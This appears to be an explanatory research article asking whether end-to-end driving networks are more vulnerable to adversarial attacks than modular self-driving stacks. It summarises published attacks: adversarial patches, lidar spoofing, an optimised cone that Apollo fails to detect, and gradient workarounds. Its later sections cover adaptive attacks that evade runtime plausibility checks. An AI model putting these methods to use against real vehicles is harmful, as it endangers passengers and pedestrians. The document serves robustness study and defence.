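# Whether end-to-end driving policies are more adversarially fragile than modular stacks

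## Modular stacks, end-to-end policies and the attacks on them

Self-driving software turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands, and engineers build it in two broad ways. A modular stack is a chain of separately built parts that detect the objects around the car, track them, predict where they will go, plan a path and steer along it. The parts exchange outputs that have a fixed format and a physical meaning, such as a box around a car or the position of a lane line. An end-to-end policy is a driving model that developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or a control command.

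Both designs contain neural networks, which are known to be vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes in input that can produce large errors in output. On a road, such an error can cause a collision. Engineers disagree about which design is easier to attack. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody seems to have attacked both under matched conditions, and the evidence comes from separate experiments on one design or the other.

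### One pedestrian, three architectures

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. She is 30 metres ahead and two metres to the side of the car's lane. The car will be level with her in just over two seconds.

In a modular stack, a camera supplies a frame, lidar may add a cloud of points measured with laser pulses, and localisation software places the car on a map. The detector might then output a box labelled "pedestrian", 30 metres ahead and two metres from the lane, with confidence 0.9. The tracker matches this box with boxes from earlier frames and adds a velocity, say 1.4 metres a second towards the lane. The predictor extends the track into a path that enters the lane in about a second and a half. Because that path crosses the car's own, the planner outputs a new trajectory that stops the car before it reaches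 the pedestrian. The controller turns the trajectory into brake pressure. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the same order for the classical design. Real stacks can be longer. Stanley, the driverless car that won a 2005 desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, ran about thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

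The box, the track and the predicted path are intermediate outputs, physically meaningful results that the stack produces before it plans. If the car fails to brake, an engineer can check whether the box was missing or the prediction was wrong. However, later parts of the stack cannot recover what the box leaves out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a car hidden in the dark whose headlights reflect off other objects. A stack that reduces the scene to object locations cannot use that reflection. The box also omits details such as a pedestrian looking at her phone, which the camera frame may show. Even the detector's uncertainty is often not passed on, so the planner may treat a doubtful box and a near-certain one alike.

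A direct policy feeds the frame into a single network, usually together with the car's own speed and steering (its ego status) and a navigation instruction, and has no separate detector, tracker or predictor. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites one such model, CIL, which maps an image, some measurements and a high-level command straight to a driving action. The network's intermediate values are large arrays of numbers, and no entry has an agreed meaning such as "pedestrian, 30 metres". Engineers also can't split the network into perception and control, because end-to-end training leaves no clean break between the two, as *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) notes.

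An end-to-end driving network usually learns to brake for pedestrians through imitation learning. Developers compare its output with what a human driver did in the same recorded scene, then calculate how the error would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. These slopes make up the gradient, which is calculated from the output back to the layers that take in the pixels. Developers adjust every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error and repeat this over many scenes, until the network brakes when the frames show someone stepping into the road.

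A modular end-to-end planner combines the two designs. It has named stages for detection, mapping, motion prediction and planning, but its developers train them jointly, so an error in the planned path also changes the detection stage's weights. The stages pass on query features, which are learned vectors, typically of a few hundred numbers, that each carry information about one object or map element. For example, one vector might represent a pedestrian. The detection stage can decode it into a box that an engineer can view, but the planning stage works largely from the vector itself, which may include information the box omits, such as the pedestrian's posture. UniAD and VAD, two research planners that recur in the attack literature, broadly follow this design.

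### How far the labels reach

Tampuu and colleagues call a system end-to-end when a neural network makes the main driving decisions, whatever its inputs and outputs and however many stages its training had. The definition has to be broad because most research agents that carry the label output a few waypoints, the places where the car should be over the next few seconds, rather than a steering angle. A classical controller then turns the waypoints into driving commands. This is commonly a PID controller, a short formula that corrects the steering according to how far the car is off its path, how long it has been off and how fast the gap is changing. The last step of the pedestrian scene, from path to brake pressure, can therefore run on the same kind of code in a modular stack and in an end-to-end agent.

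Some other agents also learn object detection or depth estimation as auxiliary tasks during training. Engineers can inspect these outputs, but the planner doesn't depend on them.

Modular stacks contain many learned components. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of security risks, describes a modular system as a set of functions, each performed by one or several AI models. The term "modular" refers only to how the parts connect, whether they are learned or written by hand. An attack on a neural detector targets the same kind of component in either design.

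Companies mix the designs further. Nvidia has presented an architecture in which a classical stack and a learned reasoning model each propose a path and an arbitration layer picks one in real time, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry summit in Japan. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, combines end-to-end learning with hand-written rules and maps. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, treats such hybrids as a separate class. An attack experiment on a network alone therefore doesn't test the whole car, which may have a controller, rules or a second stack behind that network.

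### The attacks

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two strategies for attacking a model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds malicious examples to the training data so that a trigger later causes a wrong output. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and manipulates its inputs while it is running. The comparison between modular and end-to-end driving depends mostly on evasion attacks.

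The simplest evasion attack to define is a bounded change to the pixels. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The limit is written as a fraction because researchers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, if x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every number i in the image. To a person, the altered image looks unchanged or faintly noisy.

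Such small changes can have a large effect because a one-megapixel frame holds three million color values, and the attacker can shift each one in whichever direction increases the model's error. If the model's output were a weighted sum of these values, the attacker could shift it by 8/255 times the sum of the absolute weights, which may be large over three million terms. Deep networks are more complicated, but close to a given image they often behave enough like weighted sums for the method to work. The attacker uses the same kind of gradient that developers use in training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step that increases the error, then cuts back any change that exceeds the budget.

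Changing pixels in this way requires access to the image somewhere between the camera and the computer. Someone with that much access could probably cause harm by simpler means, so bounded pixel attacks are mainly useful for measuring how sensitive a model is. An adversarial patch is closer to a real threat on the road. It is a pattern printed or displayed on a surface, such as a poster or the back of the parked van. The pattern can cover only a limited area, but it can change that area's appearance by any amount. It has to work from many distances and angles, in different light and after a printer has distorted the colours. Attackers usually deal with this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views at once.

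Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attack uses the model's weights to compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, and instead either sends inputs to the model and observes its outputs or optimises the pattern on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target. Carmakers rarely publish weights, so white-box results usually assume more access than an outsider would have. An adaptive attack requires more knowledge than white-box access to one network, because the attacker designs it to get past the defences and every other relevant part of the system.

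A per-frame attack computes a new perturbation for every image, so on a moving car it must finish in the fraction of a second before the next frame arrives. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed in advance over many images, that misleads the model across different scenes. It tends to be weaker on any single image but requires no live computation. A patch printed on a van is similar in that it stays the same as the car approaches.

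### The tests

Researchers measure the damage from an attack in open-loop or closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a scene from recorded driving and outputs a path, but that path does not affect the next frame. A common score is the planning error, or L2 error, which is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car carries out the plan, so the next image depends on where the car has gone.

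An attack that bends the path by a metre can look equally bad on the first frame in open-loop and closed-loop tests, but only the closed-loop test shows what the car does next. The car may correct itself once the pattern is out of view, or it may drift into a position that the training data never contained. Tampuu and colleagues describe this second problem, distribution shift, for policies that imitate humans. If the expert always kept near the middle of the road, the model has no examples of how to recover from the edge.

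An attack succeeds at the component level when one model makes an error, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in a frame, and at the system level when the vehicle does something wrong, such as hitting the pedestrian. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that fooled a model often failed to affect the car's behavior. Their search for attacks assessed at the system level began with 9,748 papers. Filtering by publication venue left 1,125, and they based their taxonomy on 21 papers.

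### End-to-end driving on the road

This was largely a laboratory question until a few years ago. *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026), a Reuters report published by TimesLIVE, describes end-to-end driving as an obscure experiment a decade ago and says many developers now deploy it at least in part.

Tesla provides the clearest numbers on deployment. According to the engineers Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network from camera input to vehicle actuation. Outsiders know such designs only second-hand, and they write that the latest version "potentially" contains a mixture of models. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions, up from 0.95 million a year earlier, including customers who bought the software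 outright. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026), citing the company's presentation, reported that the figure rose to 1.75 million in the third quarter and that over 75% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription.

These customers must keep watching the road, so in principle a human could prevent a successful attack from causing a crash. Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis lack this safeguard. Tesla listed the unsupervised service as ramping up in six cities in Texas and Florida, and Teslarati reports a total of nearly two million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026.

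Wayve, a London company that sells an end-to-end system to carmakers, is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it announced supervised rides in London through Uber, which it described as the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the UK (Wayve, 2026). Later that month Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement to put the system into cars within two years (Lambert, 2026). Nissan plans to use the system in a van in Japan by March 2028, although Nissan's technology chief told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

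Carmakers are choosing architectures now for vehicles that will stay on the road for many years. Regulators are also making decisions, and Teslarati expects a vote on EU-wide approval of FSD in December. With either design, a manufacturer copies the same network into a whole fleet, so a pattern that works against one car may work against many others.

### Two intuitions

People who think about attacks on these systems tend to start from one of two views, both drawn from a wider safety debate that hardly considers attackers. The first is that modular stacks are harder to fool, because checks can catch a missing pedestrian or an impossible track, the planner's rules stay as the engineers wrote them, and an attacker has to get past several modules. An end-to-end policy, by contrast, gives the attacker a single path for gradients from the steering output back to the pixels. Waymo's remark to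 Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale" fits this view. The second view is that modular stacks are more fragile, because an attacker has to break only one module for every later one to work from false information. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. An end-to-end policy, on this view, has no single detection to erase and can draw on other cues in the scene. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, credits end-to-end systems with "superior robustness", and Wayve's vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" when the unexpected happens.

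## What it means for one driving system to be more fragile than another

Both views predict that an attacker will cause more crashes with one design than with the other. Testing them requires a measure that applies to both designs, and the obvious one is how much extra harm an attacker can cause.

### A definition

Let H(s, a) be the rate of harmful outcomes when system s drives through a fixed set of scenes under attack a. If the attack is a poster on the parked van and the car hits the pedestrian in 12 of 100 runs, H(s, a) is 12%. H(s, no attack) is the rate in the same scenes without the attack. The fragility of s is then

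F(s; B, K) = max H(s, a) − H(s, no attack)

where the maximum covers every attack that fits within a budget B and that an attacker with knowledge K could design.

Researchers have to decide what counts as harm before they run the test. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count any departure from the system's functional or safety requirements, including needless stops as well as collisions. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used a narrower criterion for a system that keeps a car centred in its lane. To count as a success on a highway, the attack had to push the car 0.735 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. If attacks mostly make one design stop and the other swerve, which design looks worse may depend on whether needless stops count.

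Subtracting H(s, no attack) removes the failures that would have happened without the attack. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked Apollo, Baidu's open-source modular stack, with a traffic cone whose shape they had optimised to escape detection. In simulation, the car hit this cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal cone. In that scenario, F is 100 percentage points for an attacker who can place one such cone on the road and knows the perception algorithm fully. The normal cone is a better baseline than an empty road, because any obstacle might cause some collisions.

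The budget B limits what the attacker can change, for example each pixel by up to 8/255 or one square metre of a van's surface, and which sensors the attacker can reach. The same number may not be an equivalent budget for two designs, since a pixel limit gives the attacker more pixels to change in a system with six cameras than in a system with one. Physical budgets are easier to compare because a poster on a van is the same for every car that passes it.

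B should also include whether the attacker can choose a new pattern for each scene. Suppose one poster causes crashes in 10 of 100 scenes and a second poster causes crashes in 10 others. An attacker who must use the same poster in every scene causes crashes in 10% of them, while an attacker who can choose between the two posters for each scene causes crashes in 20%.

K is what the attacker knows, such as the network's weights, the planner's rules or the map. Neither extra knowledge nor a larger budget can reduce F, because the attacker is free not to use it. But the ranking of two systems can change as B or K grows. A modular stack might resist faint pixel noise better than an end-to-end policy and resist posters worse, in which case neither is more fragile overall.

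These symbols correspond to what security researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The paper argues that without these assumptions, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could alter the network's weights. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing published success rates across threat models or objectives. For example, the success rate of a poisoning attack measures a different risk from how much a patch degrades driving.

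The comparison also depends on which components s includes. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li et al., 2025) tests attacks on several end-to-end agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The attacker knew the weights of the image network but not the controller or the rules that compare the car's position with its GPS route. Against an agent called TCP, a patch bent the path that the network predicted, but the car stayed in its lane until the researchers switched off the rules. The attack therefore succeeded against the network but not against the complete agent, though an attacker who knew the rules might have done better.

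### Two systems with invented crash rates

Suppose researchers test a modular stack M and an end-to-end policy E in the same scenes, with the same B and K. The numbers below are invented.

| System | Collisions without attack | Collisions under attack | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6 times |
| E | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2 times |

M is worse when measured by the increase or the ratio, and E is worse when measured by the final level. F uses the increase because it measures the harm the attacker adds. The ratio depends heavily on the baseline and is undefined when the baseline is zero, as it was for Apollo and the normal cone. The final level mixes the effect of the attack with how well the system drives without one.

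Passengers should still care about the collision rate itself. If a share p of drives face the attack, M collides in 2 + 10p percent of all drives and E in 8 + 8p percent. M's rate is lower for every p from 0 to 1, so M is the safer car even though it is more fragile.

The increase, F, can make a system that drives very badly look robust. If a system crashes in 95% of scenes without an attack, its F can't exceed 5 points. Researchers should therefore report the crash rates with and without the attack, along with the difference. They also need many runs, because with 100 independent runs for each of the four rates, the two-point gap between the increases has a standard error of almost six points. Reducing that error to one point would take about 3,300 runs per rate.

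The baseline also helps separate the effects of attacks from ordinary difficulty. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes early end-to-end stacks as more sensitive to distribution shift. If the test scenes include unfamiliar conditions, that sensitivity raises H(E, no attack). The sensitivity may suggest that E will also respond badly to adversarial inputs, but F has to be measured separately.

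### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Nobody can compute the maximum in F exactly, because that would require finding the best of all possible attacks. Researchers try some attacks and report the worst result, so a measured F is a lower bound. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the corresponding shortfall for a model "obscurity". If F̂ is the measured fragility and g is the amount the attacks missed, then

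F(E) − F(M) = [F̂(E) − F̂(M)] + [g(E) − g(M)]

A comparison of measured values is trustworthy only if the second bracket is small.

A weak attack can make the more fragile of two systems look more robust, as happened in image classification. Uesato and colleagues compared defences on small photographs, where the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Under the original style of evaluation, PixelDefend, which cleans an image before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy, while adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, kept 47%. A stronger attack then reduced PixelDefend to below 10%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also broke PixelDefend but could not overturn the published result for adversarial training.

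Athalye and colleagues traced many such errors to obfuscated gradients. A defence obfuscates gradients when it leaves the harmful inputs in place but makes the gradients missing, incorrect or useless to the attacker. The cause may be a step with no usable gradient, randomness in the model, or a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

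Modular stacks can block gradients even if nobody intended a defence. Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.62 and a filter keeps every box that scores at least 0.5. If the attacker changes some pixels and the score falls to 0.61, the filter still keeps the box and the plan doesn't change. The gradient of the plan is therefore zero, and an attacker who follows it gets no direction for the next step. Further changes could push the score below 0.5 and erase the pedestrian, but the naive attack stops before then. A hand-written rule such as "ignore objects outside the lane" can have the same effect. The same attack may work on E at the first attempt, because E has a gradient all the way from the path to the pixels.

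One remedy is a smooth substitute for the blocked step. In this example, the attacker could replace the filter with

S(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(c − 0.5)))

where c is the detector's score. At c = 0.62, S is about 0.77, and lowering the score by 0.01 lowers S by about 0.018, so the attacker can now see that the change helped. Athalye and colleagues keep the real step when they run the model forward and use the substitute only when they calculate the gradient. In some of their tests, using the substitute in both directions was much less effective or failed completely.

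Attacks on driving software have needed similar workarounds. Apollo's lidar processing assigns laser points to grid cells, and a point is either inside a cell or outside it, so Cao and colleagues used a smooth approximation of that step. They did not have to smooth the hand-written rules that merge the camera and lidar detections, because no merging rule can restore an object that both networks have missed. Earlier attacks on end-to-end models could optimise the steering angle directly, but the steering controller in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, blocked the gradient. Sato and colleagues optimised the bend in the desired driving path instead, and their attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios. Blocked gradients evidently didn't protect either system from a determined attacker, but neither experiment shows how an end-to-end policy would have fared against the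 same effort.

Black-box search doesn't require computing the gradient. Uesato and colleagues nudge all the pixels up or down at random, then run the model once with the nudge added and once with it subtracted. The difference between the two outputs shows whether that direction helps the attack, and averaging over many nudges gives an estimate of the gradient. With this kind of search, they reduced the accuracy of a defence built on non-differentiable image processing from 15% to zero. The method works only if the nudges change the output. If the attacker can observe only the plan, small nudges may leave it unchanged because they never push the pedestrian's score across the filter's threshold. In a closed-loop test, each comparison also requires two simulated drives.

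An adaptive attack is a stronger remedy, but even researchers who attempt one often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated or weakened thirteen published defences, although the designers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each one needs tuning to its target. Running identical attack code on M and E therefore doesn't apply equal effort to both. A fair comparison would tune attacks for each system separately and use the worst result for each.

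*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) comes close to the matched comparison that driving architectures lack. It compares four types of lane detector using the same attack objective, which is to shift the probability-weighted average of the detected lane lines to one side, and measures how far the car moves relative to the same drive without the attack. However, an objective that suits one model's output may suit another's less well.

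According to Athalye and colleagues, signs that an attack has stalled include a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, or a larger budget that doesn't increase success. An attack with no pixel limit should always succeed against an image classifier. It should usually succeed against a camera-only car too, since the attacker could replace the whole view with an empty road. A car with lidar might withstand that attack because its lidar still detects obstacles, so researchers would have to check whether the lidar was the reason.

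Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. If an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, the system has not become more robust. That seems right for a poster, which the attacker can prepare over weeks. But a per-frame attack has a real time limit, which belongs in B.

*AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against end-to-end driving, reports that most attack studies target modular systems, usually through detection or lane finding. Studies of end-to-end systems are newer and often assume unrealistic white-box access. So attackers have had more practice against modular components but, in many experiments, more access to end-to-end networks. It is hard to say which advantage is larger. In the invented example, M's 12% might come from an attack that stalled at the box filter. If an attack using a smooth substitute for the filter raised it to 30%, M would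 be worse than E on all three measures.

### Architecture, joint training and the finished car

"End-to-end is more fragile" can be a claim about architecture, about joint training, or about the cars that companies deploy. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

The architectural claim is that passing boxes and tracks between stages makes a car harder to attack than passing query features or having no stages. The best evidence would come from two systems with the same sensors, training data, network size and controller, but different connections between their parts. Comparing Apollo with UniAD wouldn't test the claim, because they differ in almost everything. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* describes several designs between the two extremes, so it may be more useful to test one feature at a time, such as the box interface.

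The claim about joint training is that it makes the planned path easier for an attacker to control by changing pixels. To test this, researchers could build two copies of the same planner, train one stage by stage and the other jointly, and attack both. The copies would need identical inputs, including ego status, since a planner that relies on its own speed may react less to the camera. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that modules contribute unequally to a jointly trained planner's final robustness, and that strengthening each one against its own errors may not help the whole. This is a good reason to measure the plan as well as the detections, but the paper doesn't show what joint training changed because it has no separately trained copy for comparison.

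The claim about deployed systems concerns finished cars, including their rules, backup sensors, emergency braking and any human supervision. Testing it requires closed-loop attacks on the whole vehicle, because a successful attack on one component may never affect the brakes or steering. The answer could differ from the architectural one. A company might put strict rules behind an end-to-end policy and obtain a lower F than a modular stack without them, but the difference would be due to the rules. Accident records are weak evidence of what the best attack could do, since few people may have tried to attack these cars. Carlini and colleagues doubt that real adversaries have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

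## Whether readable intermediate outputs let a system catch an attack

The architectural case for modular stacks depends heavily on their intermediate outputs. Suppose an attacker mounts a pattern on the back of a car, and the detector in the car behind labels it "person". On a motorway, the planner might brake hard in response. But the stack also tracks the object and estimates its speed at 100 km/h. A short program could compare the label with the speed and reject the label. An end-to-end policy might brake without producing any label or track to compare.

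The argument has four premises:

1. Modular stacks produce intermediate outputs with a physical meaning.
2. Plausibility checks on those outputs catch attacks.
3. End-to-end policies have nothing equivalent to check.
4. Attackers cannot cheaply satisfy the checks.

Modular stacks produce readable intermediate outputs almost by definition. Tampuu and colleagues value these outputs for tracing malfunctions, but using them to catch an attack while the car is moving is harder. A runtime check has only a fraction of a second to detect a problem and must avoid false alarms over millions of ordinary frames, whereas an investigator already knows that something went wrong and has hours to find it.

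The outputs can also omit objects. If an attack hides a pedestrian from the first frame in which she appears, the stack has no box, class or track for her, so a check on the object list has no entry to test. Cao and colleagues attacked Apollo this way with an optimised traffic cone that both the camera and the lidar networks missed. Most of the checks below deal with false labels or invented objects.

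### Fake cars in lidar data

An attacker can fire laser pulses at a lidar sensor to add false points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) sets out to explain why earlier researchers needed only about 60 false points to make Apollo report a car directly ahead, when a real car in that position returns about 2,000.

To find out why, the researchers took the laser points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to a spot five to eight metres in front of the sensor, with nothing in between. All three detectors still reported a car every time, with almost the same confidence as before. They had learned that a hidden car returns few points, but not that something must be hiding it.

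The researchers' check, CARLO, uses the fact that a solid car blocks laser beams. It takes the cone of space that contains the detected box, as seen from the sensor, and computes

g = points behind the box / all points in the cone

Suppose the cone holds 2,000 points, of which 40 are in front of the box, 60 are false points inside it and 1,900 are behind it. Nearly all the beams went through the supposed car, so g is 0.95, whereas it should be low for a real car.

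This takes about 5 milliseconds per box, but points from the ground make the result unclear for some boxes. For those, CARLO divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates what share of them a laser beam has crossed. That share should be small for a real car, because a car is solid. The second test takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, but CARLO averages 8.5 milliseconds because it runs that test only on the unclear boxes.

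CARLO reduced the attack's success rate from over 95% to under 9.5% when the attack used the largest number of false points tested. It caught about 95% of the fake cars, and at least 99.5% of its alarms were correct. The few false alarms were all for real vehicles at least 40 metres away. The researchers considered these too far away to affect the car's immediate behaviour, although a car travelling at 110 km/h covers 40 metres in 1.3 seconds.

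The 99.5% also depends on how often attacks occur. If every test scan contained one fake car, 1,000 scans would produce about 950 correct alarms and up to five false ones. Ordinary driving without attacks would still produce the false alarms, up to about one every 20 seconds for a lidar that scans ten times a second. However, some of the boxes CARLO removed were the detector's own mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle, and detection accuracy rose slightly overall.

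### Does a person move like a car?

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) introduces a different test for cameras, PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's label matches its movement. In each frame, the tracker supplies the centre coordinates, height and width of the object's box. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward, predicts the object's class from these four numbers, without using the image's pixels. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

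The shape and position of an object's box help indicate what the object is. A pedestrian's box is usually tall and narrow and often near the edge of the picture, while the box of a car ahead is wide and stays near the middle. On BDD100K, a set of recorded drives, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of normal objects and detected 99.6% to 100% of patches designed only to make the detector call a car a person. In scenes from the CARLA simulator, the false-alarm rate was 8%.

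PercepGuard needs about five frames to reach its full accuracy. Man and colleagues put this at 0.17 seconds for a camera recording 30 frames a second. But their test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames spanned most of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 11 metres. At 30 frames a second, the boxes would move much less over five frames, and the network might need more frames.

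*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses more kinds of evidence. It estimates an object's three-dimensional size, surface texture, behaviour over time and interactions with other objects, such as one car following another. A statistical model then finds the most likely labels for all the objects together. PhySense detected over 99% of misclassifications in three datasets, with false-alarm rates of 0% on one and about 5% on the other two. It also suggested the correct label in more than 98% of cases. When Yu and colleagues removed object size and retrained the model, that share fell to 70%, the largest drop for any of the four kinds of evidence.

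Yu and colleagues also retested PercepGuard on their own attacked examples. It detected 95.9% of the attacks, close to the original result, but its false-alarm rate was 23%, compared with 5% originally. They attribute this partly to missing frames. When an attack works only intermittently, the object seems to jump between positions, and a cyclist can appear to move as fast as a car. Competing researchers have some interest in an unfavourable result, but the difference suggests that the original false-alarm rate may not hold in other conditions.

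Newer checks cover other attacks. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues) reconstructs an object's parts and matches them against its detections and tracks, to catch attacks on the tracker as well. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) looks for inconsistencies over space and time that indicate a spoofed sensor.

### What an alarm is worth

A false-alarm rate of 5% per object can mean frequent false alarms, because a car in traffic passes many objects. The part of BDD100K that Man and colleagues drew on has about 130,000 objects in 1,600 videos of 40 seconds each, or roughly 80 objects per video. If the 5% rate held for all of them, PercepGuard would raise about four false alarms in 40 seconds, too many for a car to brake for each one.

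The car's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the detection rate. If the planner ignores every object that fails the check, a false alarm may make it ignore a real pedestrian. If the car slows down whenever a check fails, an attacker can cause needless stops by triggering the alarm. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues would count those stops as harm. A gentler response is to keep the object's position and treat only its label as unreliable. In the motorway example, PhySense's suggested labels would let the planner keep its distance from the object ahead while treating it as a vehicle.

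These detection rates don't measure how many crashes a check prevents. Man and colleagues left planning and control out of their study. Yu and colleagues recorded attacks with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, then ran their own detector and check on the videos. In simulation, they found that the delay from PhySense moved the car less than three centimetres off its normal path on average, which is good evidence that the check doesn't disturb driving. Measuring the check's effect on fragility, F in the earlier definition, would require closed-loop attacks with the check switched on and off.

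### Attackers who target the check

The results so far mostly concern attackers who ignore the check. An adaptive attacker has to do two things at once, so if m is the share of attempts that fool the detector and d the share of those that the check catches, the attacker succeeds in

S = m × (1 − d)

of all attempts. Trying to raise 1 − d usually lowers m, because some changes that would fool the detector also trigger the check.

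Man and colleagues gave an attacker the weights of both the detector and PercepGuard. To make the detector label a car as a person without PercepGuard noticing, the patch had to change the label and reshape the bounding boxes, for example from wide to tall. With a patch 60 pixels wide in a 416-pixel-wide image, m was 87.6% and d was 85.7%, so S was about 12.6%. With the same patch size, an attacker unaware of the check had an S of zero. A 60-pixel patch covers the whole back of most cars in the dataset. With a 20-pixel patch, PercepGuard still caught almost 99% of the adaptive attacks.

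The check detected more adaptive attacks when it also used the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. A "person" who stays directly ahead of a car doing 60 km/h is implausible whatever the shape of the box. Detection rose from 85.7% to 99%, but the first figure came from real recordings and the second from simulated ones, so some of the improvement may be due to the change of dataset. In the same simulation, detection fell to 85% if the attacker could also falsify the speed sensor, and to 73% if the attacker controlled the camera, speed sensor and lidar together.

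An attacker who could project light over more than half of the picture did much better against the version of PercepGuard without speed data, which caught only 42% of these attacks on real recordings. That figure may be too high, because the success rate printed beside it implies a detection rate of about 29% under the paper's own formula.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) report the most damaging result for checks of this kind in *ADC*. Several of them had helped design the check they attacked, which tests whether the objects in a photograph belong together. If an attack causes a stop sign to be labelled as a speed limit sign, for example, the new label is out of place at a junction. For each region of the image, the check takes a list of internal features describing the region's surroundings. A small network trained on normal examples of the region's predicted class then reconstructs the list,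 and a large error triggers an alarm.

Yin and colleagues could not send gradients from the check back to the pixels, because the detector and the check were separate networks. They worked around this in three steps. First they changed the image until the detector gave the wrong label. Then they kept the image fixed and adjusted the list of features until the check's error was low. Finally they changed the image again so that the detector produced both the wrong label and the adjusted features. In one example, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and part of the car park as a table.

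The method was tested on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. The table gives the product of the reported rates for fooling the detector and for escaping the check. The check was set to raise false alarms on 10% of normal images.

| Attacker's goal | VOC, unaware attack | VOC, adaptive attack | COCO, unaware attack | COCO, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
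| Hidden object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| Invented object | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

The attack also worked without white-box access. Yin and colleagues designed it using a substitute detector and a substitute check, both trained on different photographs. It still fooled the VOC detector and evaded the check in about 81% of attempts to cause a wrong label.

This attack could slightly change every pixel in the picture, which someone with a poster cannot do. When it could change only the target object, it still got the object mislabeled and escaped detection in about 59% of attempts on VOC. It succeeded less often in photographs with more objects, probably because the attacker had to keep more of them consistent. Street scenes tend to be crowded, and video must also be consistent over time, so the attack may succeed less often against a moving car.

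Checks tied to physical limits have held up better, although only their developers have tested them against adaptive attacks. The attack on CARLO tried to shrink the detected box so that it would contain less free space. It failed, and the researchers explain that their method moved all the false points together, which hardly changes the box's size. An attacker who placed points one at a time might do better. Still, a spoofer limited to 200 points, the most in their tests, can't easily imitate a surface that returns 2,000 or remove the real points behind it.

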